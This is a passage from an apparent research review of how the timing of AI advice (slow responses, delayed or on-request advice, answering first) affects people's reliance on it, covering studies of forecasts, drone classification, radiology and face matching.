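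Records from working systems could show which of these happens, but reading times alone would be misleading. Staff decide how long to look, and they look longer at difficult cases, where they are also more likely to disagree with the AI. Queue length is a better measure of pressure because it depends mostly on how many passengers or samples arrive. An airport could compare how often staff accept the same kind of advice at busy and quiet times, provided that the difficulty of the cases and the staff on duty are similar. To separate greater deference from worse first answers, it would also need to record each officer's judgment before the advice, at least for a sample of cases. Measuring overreliance would require the correct answers as well, and border officers seldom learn about an impostor they let through. The airport could address this by mixing test cases with known answers into the ordinary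 work.

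## Delaying the advice or asking for an answer first

Designers can also add time by making an AI answer slowly, showing its advice only on request, or holding it back until the person has answered. Unlike the long windows in the student task, these designs let people look at a case before the AI's answer can anchor them.

### Thinking during the wait

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggested in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that slower responses might be worthwhile when software advises on something like parole, even though fast ones suit a word processor. They ran online and in-person studies in which people made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm. The algorithm was fast for some people and slow for others, and its advice was either good or bad.

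In a thesis on the same studies, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more, and bad ones somewhat less, when the algorithm was slow. Participants interviewed in person said they had often spent the wait thinking about the task. They also compared their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

The algorithm's image alone would not explain why the two changes went in opposite directions. If slowness only made the algorithm look better, people would follow both good and bad advice more, and if it only made the algorithm look worse, they would follow both less. Suppose that time to think raises the following of good advice by *s* points and lowers the following of bad advice by the same amount, while the effect of slowness on the algorithm's image adds *c* points to both. The total change is *s* + *c* for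 good advice and *c* − *s* for bad. With made-up figures of an 8-point rise and a 4-point fall, *s* is 6 and *c* is 2. If thinking helps equally with both kinds of advice, a larger rise than fall would therefore fit a real benefit from thinking plus a small boost to the algorithm's image.

### Slowness as a clue about quality

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) studied that impression separately in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. Across seven studies, 1,928 people read how long a prediction had taken and then judged it. In one study, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and rated the accuracy of sales forecasts from 1 to 7.

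| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

People took slowness as a sign of effort whether a human or an algorithm made the forecast. But 81% thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. People see effort as care when a task seems difficult, but as little indication of quality when it seems easy.

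The preference for fast algorithms also affected choices with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions and picked three, earning a small bonus for each one that came true. Fast predictions, which had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds, received 63.5% of the choices, and the rest went to slow ones that had taken 11 to 13. (The researchers dropped a preregistered rule that would have excluded half of these participants for spending too long on each match.)

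The effect for algorithms is small and depends on the setting. The drop in the sales study was 0.22 points. In a supplementary study, people rated an algorithm of average expertise as *more* accurate when it was slow.

These results are compatible with Park's. In the slow-algorithm studies, the delay gave participants extra time and may also have affected their impression of the algorithm, while participants who only read about a delay got no extra time. The two sets of studies also measured different things, and a person can think less of a slow algorithm overall but still get better at telling its good advice from its bad.

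With chatbots, a delay can have the opposite effect. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which started each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after the shortest wait, and at 6.09 and 6.11 after the longer ones. Their trust in the information did not differ detectably. This fits the explanation based on difficulty if people think writing and giving advice are harder for a machine than calculating a forecast.

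Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it to mean that the AI was thinking and 14% suspected a technical problem. Only five described doing something useful, such as planning their next question. Someone waiting for a draft has nothing to check yet, so a delay before the advice probably helps only when people already have the material they need to form their own estimate, such as a picture they are judging.

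In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) separated the length of a wait from what people see during it, using data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes replaced a fresh answer, which appears as the model writes it, with a stored one that filled the screen almost at once. Among votes that picked a winner, the same texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions incorrect more often.

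When answers appeared gradually, longer waits did not detectably make people more likely to vote for them. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22%. People therefore seem to have favored answers because they could see them being written, rather than because they took longer. These votes show which answer people preferred but don't measure whether they would have followed it.

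### Fast and slow advice in a drone task

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) directly links an AI's speed to how readily people accept its errors. In the experiment, 17 people in virtual reality watched a dim landscape from a drone and classified objects as targets or non-targets. A marker appeared over each object, and its colour showed the AI's answer. The fast AI coloured the marker at once and was right 78% of the time. The slow AI took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

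When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while delayed advice gives people time to form their own view, which then conflicts with the advice. The difference in reliability between the two AIs does not easily explain the result, since people would normally defer more to the more reliable one.

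A simpler explanation is that the slow advice sometimes came too late to affect the answer. Participants had only 2.5 seconds to answer after the marker appeared, and they could press the button before the marker changed colour, in which case they had no advice to defer to. The experiment also had few errors to analyse, about 33 per person for the fast AI and 15 for the slow one.

The paper's more dramatic result comes from simulated teams. The researchers combined the separate answers of the same 17 people in every possible way, and groups of eight scored 74% when the fast AI was wrong and 100% when the slow AI was wrong. The 11.7 million simulated decisions therefore add no new participants or AI errors.

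### Asking for advice or answering first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Participants made choices about nutrition with an AI that explained its suggestions. Some had to wait for the AI's answer, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

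Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that this result combines several designs, so it is hard to attribute it to any one of them. It is therefore not good evidence that waiting alone works. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, summarise research on such designs as finding better performance and less reliance on the AI, but slower decisions.

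Their own experiment tested the order of answers with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided, with no time limit, whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. The AI, a working model that their employer was considering using, gave a percentage for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more.

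Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its advice first and 89% when they gave their own answer first (one-sided p = 0.04). The difference looks small partly because most findings were clearly absent. Radiologists reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged when they saw its advice first and 65% when they answered first.

Radiologists who had answered first revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They also found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Answering first did not take longer, since both groups spent about three minutes per image on average.

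The flag seems to have influenced radiologists beyond the effect of the percentage itself. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below 60% and 48% of those it rated just above. For radiologists who gave their own answer first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Because this second group rarely revised its answers, most of its 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The advice-first group's jump was 28 points, and the extra 13 points are a better estimate of the flag's effect than the whole jump.

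Kokje and colleagues ran three preregistered face-matching experiments, also without a deadline. The AI was a real face-recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half the pairs and could press a key to request it on the rest. They requested it only 26.5% of the time.

Making the advice optional left overall accuracy about the same. It lowered accuracy where the AI was right and seemed to raise it where the AI was wrong, though the rise was not significant by itself. People who asked for the advice tended to follow it, whether or not it was right, presumably because they had asked when they were unsure.

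The second experiment always showed the AI's answer and let participants request a similarity score. The 77 participants asked for the score on 12% of the pairs the AI got right and 20% of those it got wrong, so they had some sense of which answers were doubtful. After asking, they followed the AI less. This significantly reduced their accuracy when the AI was right and did not significantly improve it when the AI was wrong.

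In the third experiment, 86 people either saw the AI's advice with the faces or answered first and saw the advice only if they had disagreed with it. The table compares this design with the first face-matching experiment and the radiology study. The radiology figures cover the findings on which experts were expected to agree most.

| Task | When the advice appeared | Right AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers accepted |
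|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | With the image | 4% | 38% |
| X-rays | After own answer | 6% | 34% |
| Faces, first experiment | With the faces | 4.4% | 30% |
| Faces, first experiment | On request | 5.1% | 23% |
| Faces, third experiment | With the faces | 6.0% | 28% |
| Faces, third experiment | Only after disagreement | 4.3% | 38% |

(The figures for the first face experiment are calculated from its statistical model, for a typical person and pair. Those for the third are calculated from its published error rates. "Accepted" includes giving the same answer without seeing the advice.)

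With the X-rays and in the first face experiment, delayed or optional advice led people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, as expected. Kokje and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, but in their third experiment, people who saw advice only after a disagreement did the opposite, rejecting fewer right answers and agreeing with more wrong ones.

Most of that agreement was coincidence. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people's own first answers were also wrong 26% of the time. In those cases they already agreed with the AI, so they saw no advice and had no reason to look again. When people saw wrong advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one about one time in six, which added another 12 percentage points to the agreement. The paper's measure of "overreliance" includes only these changes, so overreliance fell even though the total number of shared errors rose.

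Even so, this design did well. First answers were right about 88% of the time and final answers 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. People who saw the advice with the faces scored about 92.3%, which was not significantly different. Selective advice helped here mainly by correcting people's mistakes, because the AI was so accurate, but it cannot catch a mistake that the person and the AI share.

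### Long windows for unsure predictions

Asking people for their own answer first is a poor choice when the AI is usually right. In the radiology study, it lowered agreement with the AI by about four percentage points when the AI was wrong and two points when it was right. By the break-even rule given earlier, this change raises accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the AI was right on 94% of these findings, as it was overall, accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points. On the low-confidence predictions in the student task, half of which were right, the same change would raise accuracy by one point. These estimates are rough because both differences in the radiology study could have been due to chance.

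This is an argument for asking people to answer first only when the AI is unsure. Fogliato and colleagues similarly suggest that the order of work could depend on the AI's confidence, and their data give some support for this. Answering first lowered agreement with the AI by two points across all findings, but by five to eight points on findings near the 60% threshold, where the AI was least certain. Answering first may therefore have the most effect on predictions where disagreeing with the AI does the least harm.

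Designers could also withhold the AI's answer at the start of a long window. In the student task, a worker with 25 seconds might study the record without the prediction for 15 seconds, then see it for the last 10. High-confidence predictions would still appear immediately, for 10 seconds. The total time would be the same as under confidence-based time, but workers would study the record before seeing the AI's low-confidence predictions. A similar delay had little effect in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, but it applied only to people who already distrusted the AI.

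Such a delay could also lead workers to distrust the whole system, as Rastogi and colleagues suspected had happened in their unlabelled group. In one of Efendić and colleagues' football studies, an algorithm that was always slow scored 0.44 points lower than one that was always fast on the first prediction, and 0.78 points lower on the twelfth.

Explaining a delay with a message such as "this case is hard, so the AI needs more time" could make a doubtful answer look carefully considered. In two further studies, Efendić and colleagues told people that some predictions were very difficult because the forecaster had only one or two pieces of information. People rated these difficult predictions as more accurate when they were slow than when they were fast, even when they came from an algorithm. The risk is probably modest, since calling a prediction difficult lowered its rating far more than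 slowness raised it. A plain "low confidence" message would avoid suggesting that the AI had done extra work.

It would also be more honest to ask people for their own answer, or to tell them that the advice will appear in 15 seconds so that they can look first, than to pretend that the AI is still thinking. Both options give people the same time as a pretended delay. A model like the one in the student task answers almost instantly, so any pause is artificial. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is by slowing it down.

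A direct test would give everyone 25 seconds and the same confidence label on low-confidence predictions, but show the AI's answer to one group from the start and to another after 15 seconds. Total time and stated confidence would be equal, so any difference in accuracy would come from when the advice appeared.
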